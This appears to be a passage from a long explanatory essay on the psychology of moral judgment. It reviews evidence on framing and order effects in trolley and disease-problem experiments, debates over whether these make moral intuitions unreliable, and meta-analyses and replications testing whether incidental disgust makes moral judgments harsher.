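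Months of teaching might change moral views that a few minutes of teaching cannot. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies* (2023) compared students on an introductory moral philosophy course with students on other courses, and found that the philosophy course changed students' moral views and that the change went with a reduced reliance on intuition. Greater reliance on deliberation went with more confidence in judgments, but did not explain the change in views. Relying less on intuition looks like what Kahneman recommended for lines with fins, which was to discount the impression. A student who has learned to discount an intuition may still have it, so a change of view does not show that the intuition has faded.

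### Stubbornness and reasons

In a study by Haidt, people read about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say it was wrong but, as *Stranger than Fiction* recounts, struggle to explain why, a difficulty Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Some predict psychological damage, although the story describes none.

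People's judgment against Julie and Mark can be changed by argument, even though it can survive when they run out of reasons. In an experiment that Corral and Rutchick describe, Paxton and colleagues gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of Julie and Mark. Those who received the strong one judged the siblings' conduct more acceptable, provided they had two minutes to think it over. The judgment's survival without reasons also need not mean that it is encapsulated. Mikhail's point about unidentified rules applies here too, and a reader of the story may doubt that such an episode would really end so well.

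Reflection can also give people reasons to keep their original judgement. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Reflection may therefore be why someone who thinks hard about the footbridge case still refuses to push.

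Resistance to argument is weak evidence of encapsulation. An encapsulated process ignores a person's beliefs, whereas someone who sticks to a judgment for a reason is relying on them, but in either case the person gives the same answer before and after hearing the argument. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to find people who sincerely accept that their judgment was wrong and ask how the case seems to them now. The trolley experiments asked for verdicts instead. A changed verdict would not rule out encapsulation either, because an argument may lead someone to picture the case differently, which is more like covering the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion than like learning that the lines are equal.

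### Blame that depends on an illusion of cause

One kind of moral error involves a literal illusion. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* describes a display devised by the psychologist Albert Michotte, in which a black square slides across a screen until it touches a red one and stops. The red square immediately moves off at the same speed. Observers see the black square knock the red one into motion, even though, as *Exploring the influence of self-identification on perceptual judgments* points out, they know that both are only shapes on a plain background.

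In 2018 the psychologists Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez showed people an ambiguous car collision in which someone was injured. They used subtle visual cues to create an illusion that affected whether one car seemed to cause the accident. The cues had no bearing on what anyone in the scene deserved, but they changed people's moral judgments of it.

In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) argue that people assign blame by inferring what the agent was thinking and what part the agent's action played in the outcome, rather than directly from the movements they see. If so, a viewer who wrongly sees a car cause an injury can apply a sound moral principle and still blame the wrong driver, because the mistake is about what happened. On learning the truth, the viewer might still see the car cause the injury but no longer feel that its driver was to blame. The illusion would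 then be confined to vision. If the driver still seemed guilty to a viewer who was convinced of the driver's innocence, that would be much closer to a moral Müller-Lyer illusion.

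## Effects of wording and order on moral judgments

The best-known evidence that wording affects moral judgments is the disease problem, an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes against it. One group read these descriptions:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
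- Programme B has a one-third probability of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody.

The other group read these:

- Under Programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under Programme D, the chance that nobody will die is one in three, and the chance that all 600 will die is two in three.

Programmes A and C are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Programmes B and D are also the same. But *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72 percent of the people offered Programme A favoured it, and only 22 percent of those offered Programme C did. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

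### Gains, losses and the baseline

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a baseline, and that the wording suggests which baseline to use. "Save" suggests a baseline on which all 600 are dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one on which everyone is alive, so every death is a loss. When the average result is the same, people tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble, but a gamble to a certain loss.

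This pattern follows if each additional life makes less impression than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the impression grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people then has a value of about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so the certain option looks better. In the other version, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of about 16.3, so the gamble looks better. Any curve that flattens in this way gives the same result.

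Sunstein attributed the finding to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. He thought it also explained why politicians accuse their opponents of "turning back the clock", a phrase that makes a policy sound like the loss of something people already have. But loss aversion can't explain the disease problem by itself. Doubling the weight of every death raises the harm assigned to the two options to 40 and about 32.7, so the gamble still looks better by the same proportion. The flattening curve produces the preference for the gamble, and the baseline determines whether people apply the curve to survivors or to deaths.

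Kahneman took another example from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose students rejected the idea that a tax reduction for having children should be larger for the rich than for the poor. A government could also treat families with children as the normal case and charge childless households extra. The students rejected the idea that poor childless households should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones. But the reduction and the surcharge are both the difference in tax between households with and without children at a given income. The students wanted this difference to be larger for the rich when it was described as a surcharge, but not when it was described as a reduction.

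Kahneman concluded that in such cases people have no underlying preference for the wording to distort. He wrote that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance" (quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects and Mikhail's Linguistic Analogy*). The disease problem does not support so strong a conclusion, because its results are consistent with many people choosing the same programme under either description.

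Sunstein thought that judgments about future generations also depend on wording. When researchers asked people to choose between saving 100 lives now and a larger number in 100 years, the answers implied that one life today is worth 45 lives a century from now. But when asked to compare a single death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most people called them equally bad. Similarly, people reject valuing an old person "significantly less" than a young one, yet many would rather save 100 young people than 105 old ones.

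These examples are weaker than the disease problem because the questions differ in more than wording. Someone may think a future death is as bad as a present one and still prefer to save lives now, expecting better technology to prevent the later deaths.

### How large the effect is

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive description of some options, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one. When different people read the two descriptions, the average effect size (d) was 0.50, meaning that the groups' average answers were half a standard deviation apart. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, that corresponds to about 60 percent of people choosing an option under one wording and 40 percent under the other. The original experiment's result of 72 and 22 percent corresponds to a d of more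 than 1.2, which is more than twice the average.

Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that journals published positive results more readily, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got one. To correct for this bias, McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical results to stand for the missing ones, which reduced the average to 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). An effect of that size corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. The correction is rough, because small and large experiments can differ for other reasons, but the corrected effect was still clearly above zero.

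The effect was about the same online as in the laboratory. It was slightly larger among students than non-students, and slightly larger when lives were at stake, but neither difference was statistically significant. The disease problem in its original form produced a larger effect (0.55) than the other scenarios pooled (0.46).

About 85 percent of the results came from the disease problem or from variants that changed details such as the catastrophe or the number of lives. The variants produced effects as large as the original, so the few scenarios of other kinds must have produced smaller ones. In the disease problem, participants also say which programme they favour, which they can do without thinking it wrong to choose the other. McDonald and colleagues counted these answers as moral judgments, although they excluded studies that collected only preferences. Their average is therefore good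 evidence about one kind of policy choice, but much weaker evidence about moral judgment in general.

Results for the trolley cases are mixed. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half of their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas worded in terms of saving. More people agreed with diverting the trolley under the saving wording. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* describes an experiment in which 1,040 people chose what to do in the trolley dilemma, and their choices did not differ significantly between the two wordings. Further tests indicated that any effect was very small. There was weak evidence that the result depended on which part of the dilemma was reworded, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the pattern did not appear consistently when they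 varied the analysis.

Wording can affect people's choices without changing what the majority chooses. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, participants gambled with lives 42 percent of the time when the options mentioned losses and 18 percent when they mentioned gains. For money, the figures were 65 and 27 percent. The wording affected decisions about lives somewhat less than decisions about money, and people usually chose the certain option for lives under both wordings.

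### What the same person would have answered

Tversky and Kahneman's two percentages came from different people, so they don't reveal how many individuals would have changed their choice if they had read the other description. Everyone belongs to one of four types, and the two percentages are compatible with very different mixtures of them:

| How a person would choose | Fewest people affected by wording | Most people affected by wording |
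|---|---|---|
| Certain option under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| Certain option for "save", gamble for "die" | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble for "save", certain option for "die" | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |

Two different mixtures of people could produce the same result, in which 72 percent choose the certain option when they read "save" and 22 percent when they read "die". The choice depends on the wording for 50 percent of people in one mixture and 94 percent in the other. The higher figure is implausible because it requires more than a fifth of people to choose the certain option only when they read "die", but only an experiment that shows both wordings to the same people can rule it out.

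McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles with experiments of this kind. The average effect size was 0.67, but it is not comparable with the 0.50 from the other experiments, because it measures how much people's judgments shifted relative to how much those shifts varied from person to person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

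Such experiments can understate or overstate the effect of wording. Participants who notice that the two descriptions are equivalent may repeat their answer to look consistent, which would hide the effect. But people also change their answers when the wording is essentially the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, an agent could save several people, but one other person would die as a result. Only the characters' names changed, which made the stories harder to recognise.

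On average, 14 percent of the judgments crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and more than half of the participants reversed at least one. Few of these reversals seem to have resulted from reflection. When the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed an answer before were more likely to change again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

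If 30 percent of people answer differently after a change of wording, an experimenter should suspect that nearly half of those who changed their answers would have done so anyway. A comparison group that reads the same wording twice would show how many. The distinction matters because random changes only add noise, whereas a wording that everyone has read produces bias.

How people are asked to judge acts can matter as much as how the acts are described. *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who rated each act separately considered the direct killing worse, but people who rated the two side by side considered it better. The paper also describes the same reversal within individuals. This is probably because the number of people saved is hard to evaluate alone but easy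 to compare, so it counts for more when people see both numbers. The side-by-side judgment uses more of the relevant information, but someone who thinks direct killing is wrong however many it saves can reply that the comparison makes the numbers too prominent.

### Information in the wording

A change of answer shows an error only if the two descriptions convey the same thing, and they may not. Mandel suggests that people read "200" as "at least 200". The psychologist Craig McKenzie argues that a speaker's choice between two accurate descriptions can itself be informative. An official who tells the public that a programme will save 200 people, when she could have said that 400 will die, probably wants them to support it. Listeners who know less than she does may be reasonable to treat her wording as a recommendation.

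Sunstein accepted that some participants might respond to such clues, but thought wording would still strongly influence their moral intuitions. McDonald and colleagues replied that the objection needs checking case by case and does not change their estimate of the effect's size.

In the experiments, researchers assign the wordings at random, so the hint in the wording carries no information about which programme is better. A participant who treats it as a recommendation is applying a conversational rule in a setting where it doesn't hold, which is how heuristics generally go wrong. But that participant would be mistaken about the speaker's intentions rather than the value of lives, and the mistake should disappear once they learn how the researchers chose the words. Hints also cannot explain why someone who has read both descriptions, and so received both hints, still answers them differently.

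In other experiments, the descriptions are not equivalent. The usual text of the switch case emphasizes the danger to the five people. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes a study in which Kusev and colleagues added that leaving the switch alone would save the lone workman and kill the five. They also replaced the yes-or-no question about one action with a choice between sacrificing one workman and sacrificing five. With these changes, people were more willing to sacrifice the one. The participants had more information and were answering a different question, so the shift is not evidence of confusion. The phrase "sacrifice five workmen" also makes standing by sound like something the agent does to the five, and people disagree about whether it is.

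### The order of cases

Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of several dilemmas. One set combined the switch case with two medical cases, in which a healthy person could be killed to save five patients, either by scanning his brain or by removing his organs. Participants rated each action from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when the switch case came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. Ratings of the medical cases hardly changed.

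Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same asymmetry in an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. Of the participants who judged the trolley case first, 94 percent found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78 percent of those who had just judged the footbridge case. In either order, just under half found it acceptable to push the man. Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that judging an unacceptable act first makes people harsher about an act they would normally accept, and that the reverse seldom happens.

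In one experiment, 50 people judged five ways of saving three railway workers at the cost of one life. The cases ranged in small steps from pushing a man off a bridge to flipping a switch, as in the standard trolley problem. Half began with the push and worked towards the switch, and the other half went in the opposite order. On a scale from 1 to 6, flipping the switch averaged 4.1 among those who judged it first and 2.7 among those who judged it last. Pushing averaged 2.2 in both orders.

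The order changed the majority's verdict on flipping the switch. Of those who started with the switch, 32 percent disagreed with flipping it, compared with 68 percent of those who started with the push. In a separate group who judged the switch case alone, 15 percent disagreed. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, only three approved of any later action. Of the 17 who began by approving of the switch, 11 had begun to disapprove by the time they reached the push.

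The size of the effect is uncertain because only 25 people saw the cases in each order. Its direction is more certain, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar decline in ratings of the switch case among about 1,400 academics. Wiegmann and colleagues thought their own effect was unusually strong because the small steps between cases made it hard to see where an acceptable act began, but they did not test this by varying the size of the steps.

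Context also affects vision, usually through contrast. A grey patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one because the visual system exaggerates the difference between the patch and its surroundings. Moral judgment shifts the opposite way. Diverting a trolley seems worse just after one has considered pushing a man to his death, whereas contrast would make it seem better. Some visual effects do go in the same direction as the moral one. Thin black stripes make the grey between them look darker, for example, but white stripes also make the grey look lighter. The moral effect is one-sided in a way these illusions are not, since approving of diverting the trolley does not make pushing the man seem better.

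Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that the asymmetry arises because people feel more need to justify prohibitions than permissions. A parent has a reason ready for forbidding a child to play with knives, but not for letting the child breathe. Similarly, someone who rejects the push may formulate a rule, such as that one must not kill an innocent person, and then see that flipping the switch breaks it. Someone who first approves of flipping the switch has no such rule to apply to the push. Petrinovich and O'Neill suggested that the strength of people's first response carries over to later ones, but this does not explain the asymmetry, since strong approval should carry over as well.

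Lanteri and colleagues argued that the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction in people, which determines their judgment of that case and then influences their more detached reasoning about the switch. Wiegmann and colleagues considered this compatible with their own explanation and said they couldn't decide between the two from their data. Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann later proposed that one case draws attention to part of the causal structure of the next. For instance, a reader who has just pictured a man falling in front of a trolley may think harder about what the diverted trolley does to the man on the side track.

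These explanations differ on which judgment is mistaken. If a leftover emotion lowers the rating of the switch case, the later judgment is the distorted one. If the footbridge case prompts people to apply a rule consistently, or to notice a victim they had overlooked, the later judgment may be better informed than the first. *Framing Effects and Mikhail’s Linguistic Analogy* similarly argues against Kahneman that, if Waldmann and Wiegmann are right, people's intuitions may be about substance after all. Either way, the arbitrary order of the cases determined which verdict people gave, and the two verdicts cannot both be correct.

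### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used these findings to attack moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. His argument, which he set out in *Framing moral intuitions* (2008), has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
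2. Moral intuitions are unreliable wherever framing effects influence them.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to know that they are.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

The conclusion allows for moral knowledge, but it requires people to argue for their moral beliefs in cases where intuitionists would let them rely on how things seem.

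Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepted that framing influences moral intuitions but objected that this does not by itself make them unreliable. Eyesight is subject to error, yet most beliefs based on it are justified. Reliability depends on how likely it is that a person would have judged differently under another frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if the chance of error is as high as 45 percent, but he had not calculated that chance from the experiments.

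Demaree-Cotton estimated how often order affects moral judgments. In one experiment, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her, and participants judged versions in which the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends. When the version with strangers came first, 88 percent rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. When the version with friends came first, 66 percent did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton inferred that the order had a 78 percent chance of making no difference to a participant's judgment. The average across the experiments she reviewed was about 80 percent, which she thought was high enough for an intuition to be at least provisionally justified.

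McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, replied that she had left out many published studies and misread the differences between groups. As with the disease problem, a difference between groups gives only the minimum share of people whom the frame affected. In the car experiment, the true share could be from 22 to 46 percent.

Two experiments that Demaree-Cotton cites show that wording effects can cancel out when groups react in opposite ways. Participants judged whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five in the switch case, with either "you" or "John" as the agent. Among philosophers, 89 percent said yes for "you" and 64 percent for "John". Among non-philosophers, 65 percent said yes for "you" and 90 percent for "John". A researcher who mixed equal numbers from the two groups would have found 77 percent for both wordings and concluded that wording made no difference.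 Yet it affected at least a quarter of each group. Demaree-Cotton doubts that the change of agent is morally irrelevant, because readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's. But the problem with the calculation remains, because opposite reactions would cancel out whether or not they were reasonable.

The two sides' estimates of effect size are closer than their conclusions suggest. An effect size of 0.50 corresponds to a difference of about 20 percentage points, which gives the same 80 percent reliability by Demaree-Cotton's method. The corrected effect size of 0.22 would give about 90 percent. McDonald and colleagues concluded that intuitions are less reliable than she had claimed, but their larger set of studies supports that conclusion only through its better account of what the differences mean.

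Neither figure is an error rate. If a person's yes-or-no judgment changes with the wording, it is wrong under one wording and right under the other. So if the wording determines 20 percent of judgments, and both wordings are equally common, 10 percent of all judgments must be wrong. A single framing effect would have to determine 90 percent of judgments to produce a 45 percent error rate by itself. The judgments that stay the same may also be wrong for other reasons, so calling judgments "80 percent reliable" is too generous.

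Outside the laboratory, several influences may affect a judgment at once. If three of them each had an independent 20 percent chance of determining it, at least one would do so about half the time. Demaree-Cotton acknowledged this problem but replied that nobody had yet studied how such influences combine. McDonald and colleagues added that the reliability people should demand depends on the stakes, and that moral mistakes can have very serious consequences. That standard is sensible, but it is a better reason to require arguments before serious decisions than to judge intuition as a whole.

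Counting changed verdicts can also miss part of the effect. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing leaves most people's verdicts unchanged, it changes how strongly they hold them. This matters for anyone seeking reflective equilibrium, because if the order of two conflicting cases determines which judgment feels weaker, it can also determine which one the person gives up.

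Demaree-Cotton also expected framing to affect everyday convictions less than judgments about dilemmas. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, and most people have no settled opinion about runaway trolleys. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, insisted that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child, and he is very probably right. But the judgment that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge also stayed the same whichever case came first, and Kahneman suspected that this intuition was an illusion. Changing the order or wording exposes loosely held judgments, but it would not expose a mistaken judgment that everyone holds firmly.

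## Whether unrelated disgust makes moral judgments harsher

Disgust is called incidental when its source has nothing to do with the act being judged. Almost everyone agrees that a bad smell in the room has no bearing on whether it is wrong to take a bribe. If the smell made people condemn the bribe more severely, they would be making a mistake by their own standards, and no moral theory would be needed to show it. Someone can defend a larger award for the man whose usual shop was closed, or treat "200 people will be saved" as a recommendation, but it is hard to see how anyone could defend letting a smell influence their judgment of a politician. It would also be clear which judgment was distorted, because everyone would trust the one made in clean air.

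The mechanism would be attribute substitution. People asked how wrong an act is would instead judge how bad they feel when they think about it, and would mistake disgust caused by the smell for a response to the act. *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, calls this shortcut the affect heuristic.

### Three claims about disgust

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

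- Elicitation: wrongdoing makes people feel disgust.
- Amplification: feeling disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more severely.
- Moralization: feeling disgust makes people condemn acts that they would otherwise consider innocent.

Moral violations can elicit disgust without any mistake, since a person can judge that an act is wrong and then feel disgusted by it. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* calls it largely uncontroversial that people sometimes feel disgust at moral violations and often describe them in the language of disgust. In one experiment, people who had just read about a violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". Landy and Goodwin add that the everyday word "disgust" often covers anger too.

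Amplification and moralization would both be errors if the disgust were incidental. Disgust at the act itself is harder to assess. Some people, for example, cite their revulsion as a reason to oppose new technologies, and they can say that it responds to something bad about the act. Disgust suits these experiments better than anger does, because people usually get angry when they think someone has done wrong, whereas rotten food is disgusting without any wrongdoing.

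### The original experiments

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 people and told them to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, but to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the other half. The participants then read six stories about misdeeds, including shoplifting and sex between second cousins, and rated how wrong each misdeed was on a scale from 0 to 100. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing "take" and the other "often". In one story, for example, a congressman either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it. Everyone read three stories with their disgust word and three with the other word.

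Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, wrongness ratings averaged 73.9 with the disgust word and 64.7 without it. In a second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, the difference was smaller (73.4 against 69.6) and was statistically significant on one test but not on another. That experiment also included a story with no wrongdoing, about a student representative called Dan who "tries to take" or "often picks" discussion topics that interest both professors and students. Wrongness ratings for Dan's conduct averaged 2.7 without the disgust word and 14.0 with it. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." An average of 14 is near the "not at all wrong" end of the scale, so few people could have condemned Dan strongly.

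If people had mistaken the source of their disgust, the effect should disappear once they knew the real source, and it would be an ordinary bias rather than an illusion. But one participant who remembered the instruction wrote that the word "still disgusted me anyway and affected my ratings". That sounds more like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Wheatley and Haidt excluded such participants from their analysis, so it is unclear how common this was.

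In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Schnall, Haidt and colleagues used more ordinary sources of disgust. In separate experiments, participants smelled a novelty "fart spray", sat at a sticky desk near an overflowing bin, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a film clip of a drug addict searching a filthy public toilet. The smell made moral judgments harsher in general. The desk, the writing task and the film did so only among people who paid close attention to their own bodily sensations.

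In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues had 57 people rate Wheatley and Haidt's six misdeeds after drinking a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water. They excluded three people who guessed the study's purpose. Wrongness ratings averaged 78 after the tonic, 62 after water and 60 after punch, but only 15 people in the analysis had drunk the tonic.

Landy and Goodwin calculated these effect sizes for the original experiments:

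| Source of disgust | People | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
| Bad smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film clip | 133 | 0.27 |
| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

### How missing studies distort an average

Landy and Goodwin combined 31 published and 19 unpublished experiments on amplification, with about 5,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 14 points, that is about one and a half points. An experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the largest of the original experiments had 133.

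Even this average may be too high because of publication bias, the preference for positive results that also seems to have inflated estimates of framing effects. Suppose disgust had no effect, and many laboratories each compared two groups of 20 people. Some groups would differ by chance, but a difference would be statistically significant only if d were at least 0.64. If journals published only the significant results in the expected direction, every published effect would be at least that large. With 200 people in each group, the threshold would be about 0.20. Publication bias therefore tends to make published effects larger in small experiments than in big ones, and Landy and Goodwin found this pattern in the published experiments on disgust.

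Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias with trim and fill, the same kind of correction that McDonald and colleagues made for framing effects. The method assumes that without bias, the results of small experiments would scatter evenly around the average. If too many lie on the high side, it sets aside the surplus, estimates the true average from the rest, then puts the surplus back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each surplus result on the low side. Adding ten imaginary experiments to the published ones lowered the average from 0.17 to −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.10).

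As with framing, small experiments might find larger effects for a legitimate reason. For example, researchers who test people one at a time may disgust them more thoroughly, in which case the method would remove part of a real effect. Critics have also shown that the method can correct too little, so Landy and Goodwin used a version that usually adds more imaginary results. Their figure of −0.01 depends partly on that choice.

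The unpublished experiments provide a check on the corrected figure that doesn't depend on imaginary results. Their average effect was 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16). That range doesn't rule out a small effect, and the difference between the published and unpublished averages was not quite statistically significant. But an average this close to zero makes it much harder to dismiss the corrected figure as a product of the method.

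Landy and Goodwin consider 0.11 an upper bound because many of the experiments also gave participants someone to disapprove of. Viewers of the film clip may have disapproved of the drug addict, and people at the dirty desk may have been annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. Either reaction could make later judgments harsher even if disgust had no effect.

The evidence for moralization comes from only 13 experiments, with an average effect size of 0.21. The published experiments averaged 0.33, and the unpublished ones averaged 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

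### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Schnall and other colleagues also reported in 2008 that people who washed their hands after watching the film clip made milder moral judgments. That experiment had 43 participants and an effect size of 0.85. Johnson and colleagues repeated it in 2014 with 126 people and found practically no difference, although a study of that size had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

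In a 2015 reply to Landy and Goodwin, Schnall and her co-authors proposed that disgusting tastes are especially powerful, and that disgust has more influence on people who attend closely to their bodies or do not realise where the feeling comes from. These conditions make sense if people misread their own feelings. But in 2016 Johnson and colleagues found no sign that attention to the body made a difference, and they failed to reproduce the effect of recalling a disgusting experience.

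Schnall's laboratory says on the University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality* page that other researchers have replicated and extended its findings. Some have, but often only for part of their sample or for some kinds of wrongdoing. One group found the effect only in people with poor control of their attention, and another only in people who were bad at telling their emotions apart. Two others found it only for violations of purity, such as sexual taboos, though Landy and Goodwin found no such difference across all the experiments. A real effect might depend on all these things, but researchers who examine enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance.

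The proposal about taste relied heavily on Eskine's result, so Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, combined 11 repetitions of his experiment, with 1,137 people in the United States and Europe. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water. But their ratings of how wrong the misdeeds were averaged 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. The gap between the bitter drink and water was less than two points, compared with 17 in Eskine's experiment.

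Among participants who had not guessed that the drink might affect their judgments, the average rating was 72.4 after the bitter drink, 72.2 after the sweet drink and 67.9 after water. The difference between the bitter drink and water was statistically significant. Even if that difference is real, disgust is a poor explanation, because the pleasant drink had almost the same effect. The sample included too few conservatives to test Eskine's further suggestion that they are more susceptible.

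Participants' ratings of the six misdeeds were only weakly related to one another, which suggests that their average is a noisy measure of how severely someone judges. Noise makes any effect look smaller, so calling Landy and Goodwin's 0.11 an upper bound is slightly too strong, but correcting for that much noise would raise it only to about 0.16.

More recent experiments have not settled the question. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, asked 498 people in Japan to write about either a disgusting experience or an ordinary day at home. The effects on moral judgment ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, compared with 0.88 in the Japanese experiment they were repeating. But the task did not make people feel more disgusted, so the study gives little evidence about how disgust affects moral judgment.

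In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 students judge the same six acts three times, with a fish smell, a strawberry smell, and no added smell. The students condemned harmful acts, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more severely with the fish smell than with the strawberry smell. Their judgments of purity violations, such as drinking urine, did not change, although the theory that links disgust to purity implies that disgust should affect these judgments most. The sample was small, and the strawberry smell may have made the students more lenient.

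### People who are easily disgusted

A newer review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reports an average amplification effect of 0.40 across 101 studies. This seems to contradict Landy and Goodwin, but the average does not measure how much unrelated disgust, such as from a bad smell, changes moral judgment. Forty-nine of the studies were correlational, and many of these compared people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. The review also counted political and religious attitudes as moral outcomes and left out unpublished work.

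People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation, which means that differences in sensitivity account for about 5 percent of the variation in condemnation. This association is far better established than any effect of incidental disgust, but because it compares different people, it doesn't show whether a bad smell makes a person judge more harshly than they otherwise would.

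The correlation has several possible explanations that do not require disgust to distort judgment. Strict people may notice more of other people's dirt, such as dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism may also contribute, since it is associated with greater sensitivity to disgust and, in some circumstances, with harsher punishment. Even if lifelong sensitivity did make people stricter, this would not show that a passing feeling has the same effect. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* points out that there is very little evidence that lasting dispositions and momentary emotions affect moral judgment in the same way.

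The association may not be specific to morality either. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, asked 202 people to judge moral offences and imprudent acts, such as eating junk food or running in the rain. Disgust sensitivity correlated at 0.30 with how wrong they considered the offences and at 0.31 with how wrong they considered the imprudent acts. In further studies, people more sensitive to disgust also rated others as less competent and made more extreme judgments of beauty. Landy and Piazza concluded that people with strong feelings make stronger evaluations of many kinds. In the first study, disgust was still more closely associated with judgments of moral offences than anger or anxiety was, but this pattern did not clearly recur with other measures.

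Incidental disgust may still have a small effect, and Landy's *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) discusses several ways to reconcile the conflicting findings. A smelly room might also make an act seem slightly worse to someone who then corrects for the smell before answering. The experiments would miss this because, as *Moral Intuitions and Emotions* points out, they measure judgments rather than intuitions. Although incidental disgust is a well-known example of moral error, there is so far little evidence that the error occurs.

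## Outrage, betrayal and neglect of probability in judgments of blame and risk

Anger at a wrongdoer, unlike disgust at a bad smell, is related to the act a person is judging. That makes it harder to say when anger leads people into error, but there is much better evidence that anger shapes their judgments than that disgust does.

### Outrage and the size of a punishment

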